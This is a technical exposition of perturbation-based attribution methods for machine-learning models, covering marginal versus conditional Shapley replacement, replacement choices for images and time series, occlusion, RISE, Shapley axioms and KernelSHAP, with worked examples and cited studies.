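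Critics of marginal replacement object mainly that it runs the model on inputs that don't occur. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics trace this objection to *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), among other papers. The "manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.

In a variant of an example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then agree on every input that can occur. For the input (1, 1), marginal replacement gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.5 and 0 under f, and 0 and 0.5 under g. Conditional replacement gives each feature 0.25 under both models. Those who want scores true to the model will say that only marginal replacement detects a real difference between f and g, while those who want scores true to the data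 will reply that this difference appears only on impossible inputs.

Both sides can answer the main objection to their scores. Defenders of conditional scores can say that the 0.45 for x₂ measures how much x₂ reveals about the output, which is a lot. Defenders of marginal scores can say that an unrealistic input still shows how the model works. Michiels and colleagues, for instance, accept that such inputs cause problems but consider them valuable for detecting bias.

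Each side measured error against its own definition of a correct attribution, so the experiments don't settle whether conditional or marginal replacement is better. Aas and colleagues trained a linear model on three correlated features, took the conditional Shapley values as correct, and found that KernelSHAP did worse than all their conditional versions once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models with normally distributed features. They took each feature's coefficient times its difference from the mean as correct, which equals the marginal Shapley value, and found that marginal replacement was more accurate.

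Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use examples from credit risk and biological discovery to argue that the right choice depends on the application. In Michiels and colleagues' summary of the two cases, a loan applicant wants to know which features would directly change the decision, so marginal scores are suitable. A biologist studying gene expression in a blood cancer wants to find the genes involved, and conditional scores identified more of them.

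Michiels and colleagues imagine one model in two settings. In court, the model predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and ignores race, although the two are correlated in the data. The defendant needs an explanation that gives race a score of zero. In a hospital, the same formula predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and ignores obesity. A doctor may want obesity to get some credit because losing weight could lower the heart rate, although a correlation alone doesn't show that it would.

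They solve this by splitting each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence on other features. In the example with correlation 0.9, the 0.55 for x₁ is entirely direct and the 0.45 for x₂ comes entirely from dependence, so the user can see that the model ignores x₂. The direct part for x₁ is still smaller than its marginal score of 1, because whenever x₂ comes first, the calculation uses it to predict most of x₁.

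If the aim is faithfulness to the model, there is a stronger case for marginal scores than for conditional ones. Conditional replacement could hide the fault that LIME helped people find in the husky classifier, which had learned to detect the snow behind the wolves. If a generator trained on the same photographs received only a wolf's muzzle and had to fill in the rest, it would probably add snow. The classifier would then output "wolf", and the prediction would be attributed to the muzzle.

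### Replacements for images

A black or grey patch is the simplest replacement, but its sharp edges form a new shape that the network may react to. Setting the pixels to zero makes them black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but makes them the average colour if the software subtracts that average before running the network.

By default, LIME fills a removed superpixel with its own mean colour, which contrasts less with the surroundings but keeps some of the removed information. If a classifier recognises lions partly by their sandy colour, a sandy patch still counts as evidence for a lion. Covert and colleagues require the output after a true removal to depend only on the kept parts. Mean colour fails this requirement because it is computed from the removed pixels.

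Blurring a region may not remove the information a classifier uses, because blur removes fine detail but leaves large shapes. A blurred mountain is still recognisable, so a scene classifier that relies on its outline may barely change its output, and the mountain gets a low score. Blur works much better for a classifier that relies on fur texture.

KernelSHAP can fill the gap with pixels from another photograph. The inserted texture is realistic but in the wrong place, and a patch might contain something like a tiger's face. Averaging over many photographs reduces the influence of any one of them, but every composite still has visible seams.

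Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with content that suits the rest of the picture. FIDO-CA, a method that searches for important regions, works this way. The older Prediction Difference Analysis uses a simpler approximation based only on the pixels bordering the gap. The filled images look more natural, but a good generator may restore the object that was removed. If it redraws the lion's ear from the rest of the head, the classifier's output stays the same and the ear scores zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on ears. A poor generator may add something new, and the score will partly reflect that addition.

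### Replacements for time series

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, explained a network that predicts how long an aircraft engine will run before it fails. The network's input is 20 series of 160 time steps each. For LIME and SHAP, they replaced removed segments with zeros, ones, the segment's mean, uniform noise between the feature's lowest and highest values, or normally distributed noise with the feature's mean and standard deviation. The last three rows of the table list other options.

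| Replacement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Zero | zero may be a meaningful reading, such as a stopped engine or a disconnected sensor |
| One | its meaning depends entirely on how the data are scaled |
| Segment mean | it keeps the level, so it hides a model's reliance on the level |
| Noise | each value is plausible, but the sequence is far rougher than the real signal |
| Neighbouring values, such as a straight line across the gap | it keeps the trend, so it hides a model's reliance on the trend |
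| Values from the opposite class | it shows only where the two classes differ, and the inserted waves may be out of step |
| Generated signal | the generator may restore the removed wave from the waves around it |

Noise is a particular problem for networks that respond to rapid changes. If a network detects a worn bearing by its fast vibration, replacing a quiet segment with noise may raise the predicted wear. The quiet segment will then appear to be strong evidence of a healthy bearing, when the network is responding to the added noise. Random noise also makes the scores vary from run to run unless the method averages over many draws.

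Replacing a removed part with values from the opposite class measures only how much that part distinguishes the two classes, which is narrower than what the other replacements measure. For an ECG that a network classifies as atrial fibrillation, the scores show which parts separate it from a normal recording. A stretch that looks the same in both gets a score near zero, even if the network needs it to recognise the signal as a heartbeat.

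### When the replacement resembles the original

If a part and its replacement look alike, removing the part changes nothing. Occlusion and SHAP then give the part a score near zero, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that LIME does too. RISE gives it a score close to the model's average output over all masks, so the part doesn't stand out from the background.

Suppose their shape detector fires when every pixel of the shape is brighter than 0.5, and the shape lies inside one superpixel with an average brightness of 0.8. By default, LIME replaces the superpixel with its mean colour. This sets every pixel to 0.8, so the detector still fires and LIME gives the superpixel a coefficient of 0, even though the detector uses no other part of the image. If the replacement is black, the coefficient is about 1.

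The same thing can happen with an ECG. A network may classify a recording as normal because the ST segment lies flat on the baseline. Replacing that segment with zeros, or with its own mean, produces another flat segment, so the segment receives almost no attribution even though it is the network's best evidence.

A score always compares the input with some reference, even when it averages over replacements drawn from real data. In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is βⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), its coefficient times its difference from the mean, so a feature exactly at its mean scores zero, however large its coefficient. Janzing and colleagues consider this correct, since such a feature does nothing to move the output away from its average. The score is misleading only if the user takes zero to mean that the model does not use the feature. Computing the scores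 with two very different replacements, such as black and white, is an easy way to catch such cases.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

In the example with correlation 0.9, marginal replacement also often produces off-distribution inputs. If x₁ = 1, then x₂ has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44. About 16% of the time, marginal replacement gives x₂ a value below −1, more than four standard deviations below that mean. With hundreds of correlated pixels, practically every altered input is unrealistic.

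Training doesn't determine what a model does with such inputs. Taufiq and colleagues consider a model that matches the true function wherever data exist, so its training and test errors are both zero. If the model differs from the true function elsewhere, its marginal Shapley values may be completely different from those of the true function, and no accuracy test would detect this. Because LIME and SHAP both rely on unrealistic samples, anyone who controls the model can also manipulate the explanations they produce.

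One remedy is to estimate the conditional distribution and draw replacements from it. Aas and colleagues tried several ways to do this for tabular data. The simplest assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives exact formulas for the conditional distribution. Another weights each training example by how closely it matches the kept features, then takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. Weighting worked very well with few kept features, but with more, close matches became rare and the normal distribution did better. They also combined the two, using weighting for sets of up to three kept features.

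Images need a more powerful generator. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) uses StyleGAN2, an image generator, to explain a network that recognises objects in radar images. The generator learns to turn a short list of numbers into a radar image, and a second network learns to find the list that reproduces a given image. Scoring these numbers instead of raw pixels avoids treating each pixel as independent. However, one number may affect the whole image, so its score doesn't necessarily identify a region.

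Taufiq and colleagues propose *ManifoldShap*, which keeps marginal replacement but restricts it to realistic inputs. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier ĝ that outputs about 1 for realistic inputs and about 0 for others.
2. For each set S, fill the removed features by marginal replacement to get altered inputs x̃₁, x̃₂ and so on.
3. Compute v(S) ≈ Σₖ ĝ(x̃ₖ)f(x̃ₖ) / Σₖ ĝ(x̃ₖ), so that unrealistic inputs hardly count.
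4. Compute Shapley values from this v as usual.

They report that these scores are much less sensitive to correlations than conditional scores, and that changes to the model outside the realistic region don't affect them. But the scores depend on where the region ends. In the example with correlation 0.9, suppose an input counts as realistic if x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 1, which is true of about 97% of real pairs. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are then 0.64 and 0.36. If the limit is 2, they are 0.86 and 0.14. The method falls between marginal and conditional replacement, and even with the looser limit it gives some credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. With images, almost no patch taken from another photograph will fit, so ĝ will be close to 0 for nearly every altered input, and a reliable average will need a great many altered inputs.

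An earlier proposal, Joint Baseline Shapley, multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the altered input. Unrealistic inputs then contribute little, but the scores describe the product instead of the model. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample in which x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying f by the density cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone, so x₁ gets a score of zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

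Another approach is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. A network that has seen many training images with blacked-out patches can learn that black means "unknown" rather than "a black object", and images altered this way are no longer off-distribution. Covert and colleagues show that when such a network is trained with the usual loss function for classifiers, its output approximates the probability of each class given only the kept parts.

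This works best if the developer trains the original model that way. For an existing black box, the user must train a second model to reproduce the original's outputs from incomplete inputs, which Taufiq and colleagues consider even harder than training the original. The second model also learns to infer missing parts from the kept ones, so its scores are conditional and, like other conditional scores, tend to credit features that the original model ignores.

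### A test with human analysts

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of replacement matters to people who use attribution scores at work. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets, including real financial transactions that analysts check for fraud. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each, they saw the model's risk score and decided whether the case was risky. Most reviews also included a bar chart of Shapley values, while those in the control condition included no explanation. The layout never changed, so any differences between versions came from the Shapley values themselves.

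The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight versions. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. The odds ratios for clarity use the average explanation as the baseline instead.

| Replacement | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
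| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of around 0.2, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Confidence rose most with conditional scores, even though accuracy stayed the same. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely too much on a model.

Zero replacement did best on the deletion test, a common automatic measure of faithfulness, but participants found its explanations the most confusing. An accurate description of a model can be hard to read, so a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. All five datasets were tables with named features, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that the results may differ for images.

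## Occlusion and RISE: removing one patch at a time or many at random

With the parts and their replacement chosen, the next decision is which parts to remove together. Occlusion removes one part at a time. RISE removes about half the image at random, repeats this thousands of times and averages the results.

### Sliding a patch across an image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a network had located the object in a photograph or was relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most likely label became "tennis ball".

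Another of their photographs shows why it helps to test the output directly. The lettering on a car produced the strongest activity in the network's top convolutional layer, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

The score of patch j is the drop in output when the patch is removed, f(x) − f(x without patch j), or v(D) − v(D∖{j}) in the earlier notation. A negative score means removing the patch raised the output, so the patch counted against the class.

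The user chooses the patch width w and the stride s, the distance between neighbouring positions. An image W pixels wide has ⌊(W − w)/s⌋ + 1 positions in each direction. For a 224 × 224 image, patches of 56 pixels with a stride of 28 give 7 × 7 = 49 model runs, and patches of 64 pixels with a stride of 8 give 21 × 21 = 441. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used the second setting in *RISE* to compare occlusion with their own method. Both settings need one more run for the original image.

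If the stride is smaller than the patch, the patches overlap, and Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, gives each pixel the average drop over all the patches that cover it. The patch width limits the map's resolution, even when a small stride makes the map look detailed. If the network depends on one tiny spot, every 64-pixel-wide patch that covers the spot causes the full drop, and averaging spreads the score up to 63 pixels away.

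Scores near the edges are also based on fewer runs. With 64-pixel patches and a stride of 8, an interior pixel lies under 64 patches and a corner pixel under only one. According to the documentation for xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*, coverage is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the patch width. The default width of 50 and stride of 20 have this problem.

### Windows over a time series, and fixed groups

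On a time series, a window slides along the recording in the same way. For a 12-lead ECG with 1,000 time steps, a window of 100 steps and a stride of 50 give 19 positions. Removing the window from all 12 leads at once takes 19 runs of the model and shows which moments mattered. Removing it from one lead at a time takes 12 × 19 = 228 runs and also shows which lead mattered. However, the other 11 leads still show the same heartbeat, so these scores may all be small.

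The window length can be chosen to fit the signal. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) explain a network that recognises faults in mains voltage, such as dips and spikes. Their recordings have 640 samples, and one cycle of the alternating current takes 64. They use a 64-sample window because a shorter one would leave a fragment of a cycle, and the network might react to that fragment. A stride of 8 gives 73 windows.

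Feature ablation is the same calculation as occlusion, but with fixed groups. The user assigns every pixel or time step to a group, such as a superpixel, a lead or a segment, and the method removes each group once. An image with 72 superpixels takes 73 model runs, including one for the original. Captum implements occlusion as a special case of feature ablation. Other papers use the terms differently. In *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022), ablation replaces a part of the input with a value such as the mean, while occlusion removes the part completely.

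### What removing one part measures

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call v(S) the sufficiency of a set of regions and 1 − v(D∖S) its necessity. By these definitions, occlusion ranks single regions by their necessity but does not measure their sufficiency.

Occlusion also measures a feature's effect on the model's output, not on its accuracy. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) contrasts it with leave-one-covariate-out, which measures how useful a feature is for training a given type of model. A feature that changes the output a lot without improving the predictions gets a high occlusion score but a low leave-one-covariate-out score.

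Whether a patch is necessary is a poor guide to its importance when evidence is duplicated or works only in combination, as with the lion's head split between two superpixels. The same errors occur with separate objects. Suppose a photograph shows two lions. One classifier outputs 0.9 for "lion" if at least one is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Another detects pairs of lions and outputs 0.9 if both are visible and 0.1 otherwise.

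| | Either lion is enough | Both lions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both lions | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with one lion | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion score of each lion | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 1.6 |
| Effect of removing both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both errors have the same source. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if the method keeps a lion and 0 if it removes it, and write the output as

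v = v(∅) + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + c·z₁z₂,

where c is the interaction between the lions. Removing the first costs b₁ + c and removing the second costs b₂ + c. The two scores add up to b₁ + b₂ + 2c, but removing both lions costs only b₁ + b₂ + c. Duplicated evidence makes c negative, so the scores add up to too little. Jointly necessary evidence makes c positive, so they add up to too much. If m parts are all necessary together, occlusion counts their effect m times.

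Heart recordings often contain duplicated evidence. If ten beats all show the same conduction fault, removing one leaves nine, so the occlusion map may be almost blank even though the network's prediction is confident and correct. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) creates this situation deliberately by using optimisation to generate two image features, either of which is enough for the prediction. Its criterion is that a good attribution method should credit both equally. Occlusion would give both the same score, but that score would be zero, because the prediction survives when either feature is removed alone.

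### Larger patches and several sizes

A patch large enough to cover both lions reveals the missing 0.8, but it gives the grass between them the same credit. The larger patch works only if the lions are close together, because a square patch that covers lions at opposite ends of the picture also covers most of the image.

Occlusion can also combine several patch sizes. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) centres patches of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel and averages the three drops. Small patches locate fine detail, and large ones can detect evidence that is repeated across nearby pixels. For a 224 × 224 image, this would take 3 × 50,176 = 150,528 runs per network. The paper reports about two hours per image for 60 versions of its networks.

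Hierarchical occlusion saves runs by examining only promising regions in detail. Frasson, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Value of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, use it on networks that detect a rare muscle disease in scans of the lower limbs:

1. Slide a 56-pixel window across the whole image with a stride of 28, which takes 49 runs.
2. Mark each window whose removal changes the predicted class.
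3. Halve the window and the stride, and repeat inside the marked windows only.
4. Stop at a window of 7 pixels and add up the marks from all levels.

They count changes of class because large windows cause larger drops than small ones, which makes drops from different levels hard to combine. But under this rule, a window that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.6 gets no mark. Of 171 images that the smaller of their two networks classified as diseased, 109 produced a blank map with 56-pixel windows and 84 did with 112-pixel windows.

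Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation. Even with 200-pixel windows, which cover 80% of the image, 81 maps stayed blank. Frasson and colleagues suspect that the network is biased towards the diseased class and mistakes normal fat under the skin for diseased tissue. If a network outputs "diseased" even for a nearly empty image, removing parts can't change its output. Running the network once with every part of the image replaced would show whether this is happening. The sample is also narrow, since all the test images came from two people.

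A relative threshold avoids blank maps because some regions pass even if none matters much. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which compares methods for explaining classifiers of enormous images such as microscope slides, sets the threshold for the hierarchical method h-Shap at the 70th percentile of the scores at each level. Images this large need a shortcut such as hierarchical search, because ordinary occlusion with 64-pixel patches and a stride of 8 would take about 16 million runs on an image of 32,000 × 32,000 pixels. But hierarchical search can make the problem of redundant evidence worse. If hiding a large window doesn't change the output because the same evidence appears elsewhere, the search never examines the smaller regions inside it.

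### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) removes many parts at once, so it often tests one lion while the other is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues generate each mask for a 224 × 224 image as follows:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) with probability p = 1/2, and otherwise to 0 (remove).
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells gradually. Each cell now covers about 32 × 32 pixels.
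3. Cut out a 224 × 224 piece at a random position, which shifts the cell borders by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

They multiply the image by each mask and run the model. The score of pixel λ is

S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(λ) is the value of the i-th mask at that pixel, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value, here 1/2. In other words, RISE adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's output.

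Suppose the model outputs 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for four masks. Only the first two masks keep a certain pixel on the lion's head, so that pixel scores (0.8 + 0.7)/(4 × 0.5) = 0.75. Only the first and third keep a certain pixel of sky, so it scores (0.8 + 0.1)/(4 × 0.5) = 0.45, which is also the average of all four outputs. Pixels that are evidence against the class score below this average. The interpolation leaves many mask values between 0 and 1, so RISE dims some pixels instead of removing them.

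The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks and avoids scattered changes to single pixels, which can make a network's output jump erratically. The grid allows 2⁴⁹ masks before shifting, while choosing each pixel independently would allow 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶, far too many to sample well.

### Keep probability, grid size and number of masks

The keep probability p determines what kind of evidence RISE detects. Suppose each lion in the two-lion example fills one cell. Each lion then scores 0.8(1 − p)² above the background if either lion is enough, and 0.8p(1 − p) above it if both are necessary.

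| Keep probability | Either lion is enough | Both lions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

At p = 0.9 the other lion is nearly always visible, so RISE underrates duplicated evidence almost as badly as occlusion does. At p = 0.1 it favours parts that are sufficient alone. Setting p = 1/2 treats the two cases alike, but the model then receives images with about half their content masked, as it does with LIME.

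A finer grid can locate smaller objects but needs more masks. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 cells, compared with 49 in a 7 × 7 grid, and removing one small cell usually changes the output less, so the effect is harder to distinguish from noise.

The random error of a score is roughly σ/√(pN), where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs. If σ is 0.3, the error is about 0.02 with 400 masks and 0.007 with 4,000. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, about 9 and 18 times the 441 runs of their occlusion baseline.

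RISE maps are smooth because they are sums of smooth masks. They are diffuse because nearby pixels usually stay or disappear together, so a small but decisive detail, such as an eye, appears as a blob about as wide as a cell. Chance differences between masks also usually leave faint blotches in the background, and rescaling the map for display can make them conspicuous. Petsiuk and colleagues report noisy maps especially for images with objects of varying sizes.

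Even so, RISE's scores tend to vary less between runs than LIME's. A RISE score is one average over about half the masks, while a LIME coefficient is essentially the difference between two averages, one with the superpixel and one without, which is noisier. RISE also uses more masks than LIME's default of 1,000, so part of its stability comes from the extra masks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) measured a related property, stability under slight changes to the image, and found RISE steadier than occlusion and LIME on all eight networks tested.

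### RISE for time series

DIANNA's *Source code for rise_timeseries* contains a one-dimensional version of RISE. By default, it uses 1,000 masks, a grid of 8 values and a keep probability of 0.5, and it replaces removed values with the mean. An example in DIANNA's documentation uses 5,000 masks and a keep probability of 0.1 for a short radio burst from space. A low keep probability suits data in which a single spike is enough for the model to make its prediction.

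*Masking time-series for eXplainable AI* (Meijer, 2024) describes how the library makes these masks. The library draws random numbers on the coarse grid, interpolates between them to the length of the series, and removes the time steps whose values fall below a threshold, so the removed stretches vary in length. It then shifts the grid by a random offset, because otherwise some steps would be removed more often than others.

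Meijer's example has two grid values and three time steps, and the mask must remove one of the steps. The mask value at the middle step always lies between the other two, so that step is never removed. RISE divides every score by the same keep probability, here 2/3, so the middle step would score 1.5 times the average output regardless of the model.

TimeREISE, the version by Mercier and colleagues, avoids this bias by dividing each point's score by the number of times the masks kept it. It masks each channel separately and combines several keep probabilities and grid sizes, so the user doesn't have to guess how much of the series matters. With three probabilities and three grid sizes, it needs nine times as many model runs as a single setting, if each combination uses the same number of masks. *FreqRISE* (2024) applies the same weighted average to masks over frequencies, or over combinations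 of time and frequency, and converts each masked version back into a time series before running the model.

### Occlusion with a measure of uncertainty

Occlusion maps don't vary between runs, but they can differ between equally accurate networks. Chen and colleagues show three versions of their voltage classifier that all correctly recognise a dip combined with flicker. The three occlusion maps differ in whether they mark the dip, the flicker or both as decisive.

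Their method measures this variation without retraining the network:

1. Approximate the range of network weights that fit the training data by a normal distribution around the trained weights. This step, called a Laplace approximation, takes one pass over the training data.
2. Draw 100 sets of weights from this distribution.
3. Compute an occlusion map for each set, which takes 100 × 74 = 7,400 runs.
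4. Report percentiles of the 100 scores at each time step.

A high score at the 5th percentile means nearly all the sampled networks depend on that time step. For voltage dips, the 5th-percentile map placed 64% of the attribution inside the true disturbance, compared with 58% for ordinary occlusion. For complete interruptions, the share fell slightly, from 34% to 32%. An interruption is a stretch of near-zero voltage, so replacing it with zeros barely changes the signal. For spikes much shorter than the window, both methods placed about 3% of the attribution inside the disturbance.

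Unlike ordinary occlusion, this version needs the network's weights and training data, so it doesn't work on a black box. It doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. If every sampled network can recognise a fault from any one of ten cycles, all 100 maps will give those cycles scores near zero, and the narrow range of scores will make the result look reliable.

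## SHAP: averaging over all combinations of parts

Occlusion tests each part while all the others are present, and RISE usually tests it while about half of them are missing. SHAP averages a part's effect over every combination of the others, from none to all. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

### Adding the parts in every order

A part's Shapley value is the change in output when that part is restored, averaged over all possible orders of restoring the parts. In each order, the parts all start out replaced and are restored one at a time.

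Suppose a photograph has only two parts, a lion's head and its mane. The model's output for "lion" is 0.1 when both are replaced, 0.6 when only the head is kept, 0.3 when only the mane is kept and 0.9 when both are kept.

| Order | Credit to the head | Credit to the mane |
|---|---|---|
| Head, then mane | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Mane, then head | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
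| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

With M parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and s is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. Each set size gets the same total weight, 1/M.

The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the parts that produce it. In the earlier formula for two lions, with separate effects b₁ and b₂ and interaction c, each lion scores bᵢ + c/2, whereas occlusion gives it bᵢ + c. If the two lions together raise the output by 0.8, each scores 0.4 whether one lion alone is enough for the full effect or both are necessary, and the two scores add up to the joint effect. Likewise, if any one of ten identical heartbeats is enough to raise the output by 0.8, each beat scores 0.08, whereas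 occlusion gives each beat zero.

However, a score of 0.4 doesn't tell the user whether removing one lion would change the prediction, whereas occlusion answers that question directly.

### Four properties and their critics

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other way of dividing the credit has all four of these properties:

| Property | Requirement | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|
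| Efficiency | the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅) | each score is a share of the gap between the prediction and the output with everything replaced |
| Symmetry | two parts with the same effect on every set get the same score | the order in which the software lists the parts doesn't matter |
| Null player, or dummy | a part that never changes v scores zero | a non-zero score means the part affects v somewhere |
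| Additivity | the scores for v + w are the scores for v plus the scores for w | for two networks with averaged outputs, the user can average the two explanations |

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) reached the same result from a slightly different list of properties. Their main addition was consistency, which requires that a part's score not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that any other additive attribution violates consistency or fails to add up to the prediction.

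Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that Shapley values are unique only if the user accepts every required property. Without symmetry, the dummy property or additivity, other attributions also qualify. Additivity seems the hardest to justify, because someone explaining a single network has no second model to add to it.

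They also show that the scores depend on what counts as a separate feature. Under conditional replacement, adding an exact copy of one feature can change the scores of the others, even though the predictions on real data stay the same. Superpixel borders can have a similar effect. When either lion is enough for the prediction, each scores 0.4. If a border splits the second lion into two pieces, and either piece alone is enough, the three parts are interchangeable and each scores 0.27, so the first lion loses a third of its score even though its own borders haven't changed.

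One response, asymmetric Shapley values, gives up symmetry by averaging only over orders that put known causes before their effects, so a redundant copy that comes later gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the scores then depend heavily on how much the user already knows about the causes.

A more basic objection is that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows cases in which a feature irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero score while a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction.

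Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "wolf" if it detects snow or doesn't detect a collar, and 0 otherwise. The photograph shows both snow and a collar. Snow alone guarantees the output, so the collar is irrelevant by this definition. But if both are hidden and the collar is restored first, the output falls from 1 to 0, and restoring the snow then raises it back to 1. If the snow is restored first, the output stays at 1 throughout. Averaging over the two orders gives the snow a score of 0.5 and the collar −0.5.

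A defender can answer that the −0.5 is accurate, since a collar does count against "wolf" when there is no snow. But a user who wants to know what was sufficient for this output is asking a different question, and needs a set of parts that sustains the output, which Shapley values don't identify. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The four properties guarantee that Shapley values divide v consistently among the parts, but not that they explain the model correctly.

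### KernelSHAP: LIME with different weights

LIME and SHAP look unrelated, but three changes to LIME's regression turn its coefficients into Shapley values:

1. Drop the ridge penalty.
2. Require the surrogate to match the model exactly when every part is replaced and when every part is kept. This fixes the intercept at β₀ = v(∅) and makes the coefficients add up to v(D) − v(∅).
3. Give a mask that keeps s of the M parts the weight π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep s parts.

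The regression then minimises

Σ_S π(s) · (v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{j in S} βⱼ)²

over all masks except the empty and full ones, subject to the constraint in step 2. The formula for π would make the weights of those two masks infinite, which is another way to express the constraint. Some software uses a large number such as 10⁶ instead, as *shapr* (2025), a package for conditional Shapley values, describes.

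For the lion's head and mane, the regression minimises (β_head − 0.5)² + (β_mane − 0.2)² while keeping β_head + β_mane at 0.8. The targets 0.5 and 0.2 add up to only 0.7, so the best fit raises each by half the missing 0.1. This gives 0.55 for the head and 0.25 for the mane, which are the Shapley values from the table.

To see why this works for any number of parts, set the derivative of the regression to zero. All parts occur equally often in masks of each size, and so do all pairs of parts, so most terms are the same for every part. What remains is

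βᵢ = M · Σ_{S containing i} v(S) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)] + a constant.

The constant is the same for all parts and makes the scores add up correctly. Subtracting the score of part j from that of part i cancels the masks that keep both parts and leaves those that keep exactly one. The remaining masks have the same weights as in the Shapley formula for that difference. Since all the differences and the total match, the scores are identical to the Shapley values.

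Charnes and colleagues proved this equivalence in econometrics in 1988. Lundberg and Lee rediscovered it and named the method KernelSHAP. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that using KernelSHAP's weights instead of LIME's exponential weights significantly changes how the regression divides non-linear effects.

LIME and KernelSHAP also learn from very different images. About 95% of LIME's masks keep between 28 and 44 of 72 superpixels. If KernelSHAP draws masks in proportion to π, only about 10% of its masks fall in that range. Another 21% keep a single superpixel or all but one, so KernelSHAP often uses nearly empty or nearly intact images.

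### What sampling changes

With 72 parts, there are 2⁷² masks, too many to run, so KernelSHAP samples masks with probability proportional to π and fits an ordinary regression to the outputs. The regression weights the sampled masks equally because the kernel already determines how often each is drawn. The software always runs the empty and full masks as well.

Sampling preserves efficiency but not the other guarantees. The constraint makes the scores add up correctly even with very few masks, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate. A part that never changes v can get a non-zero score by chance, and two equivalent parts can get different scores.

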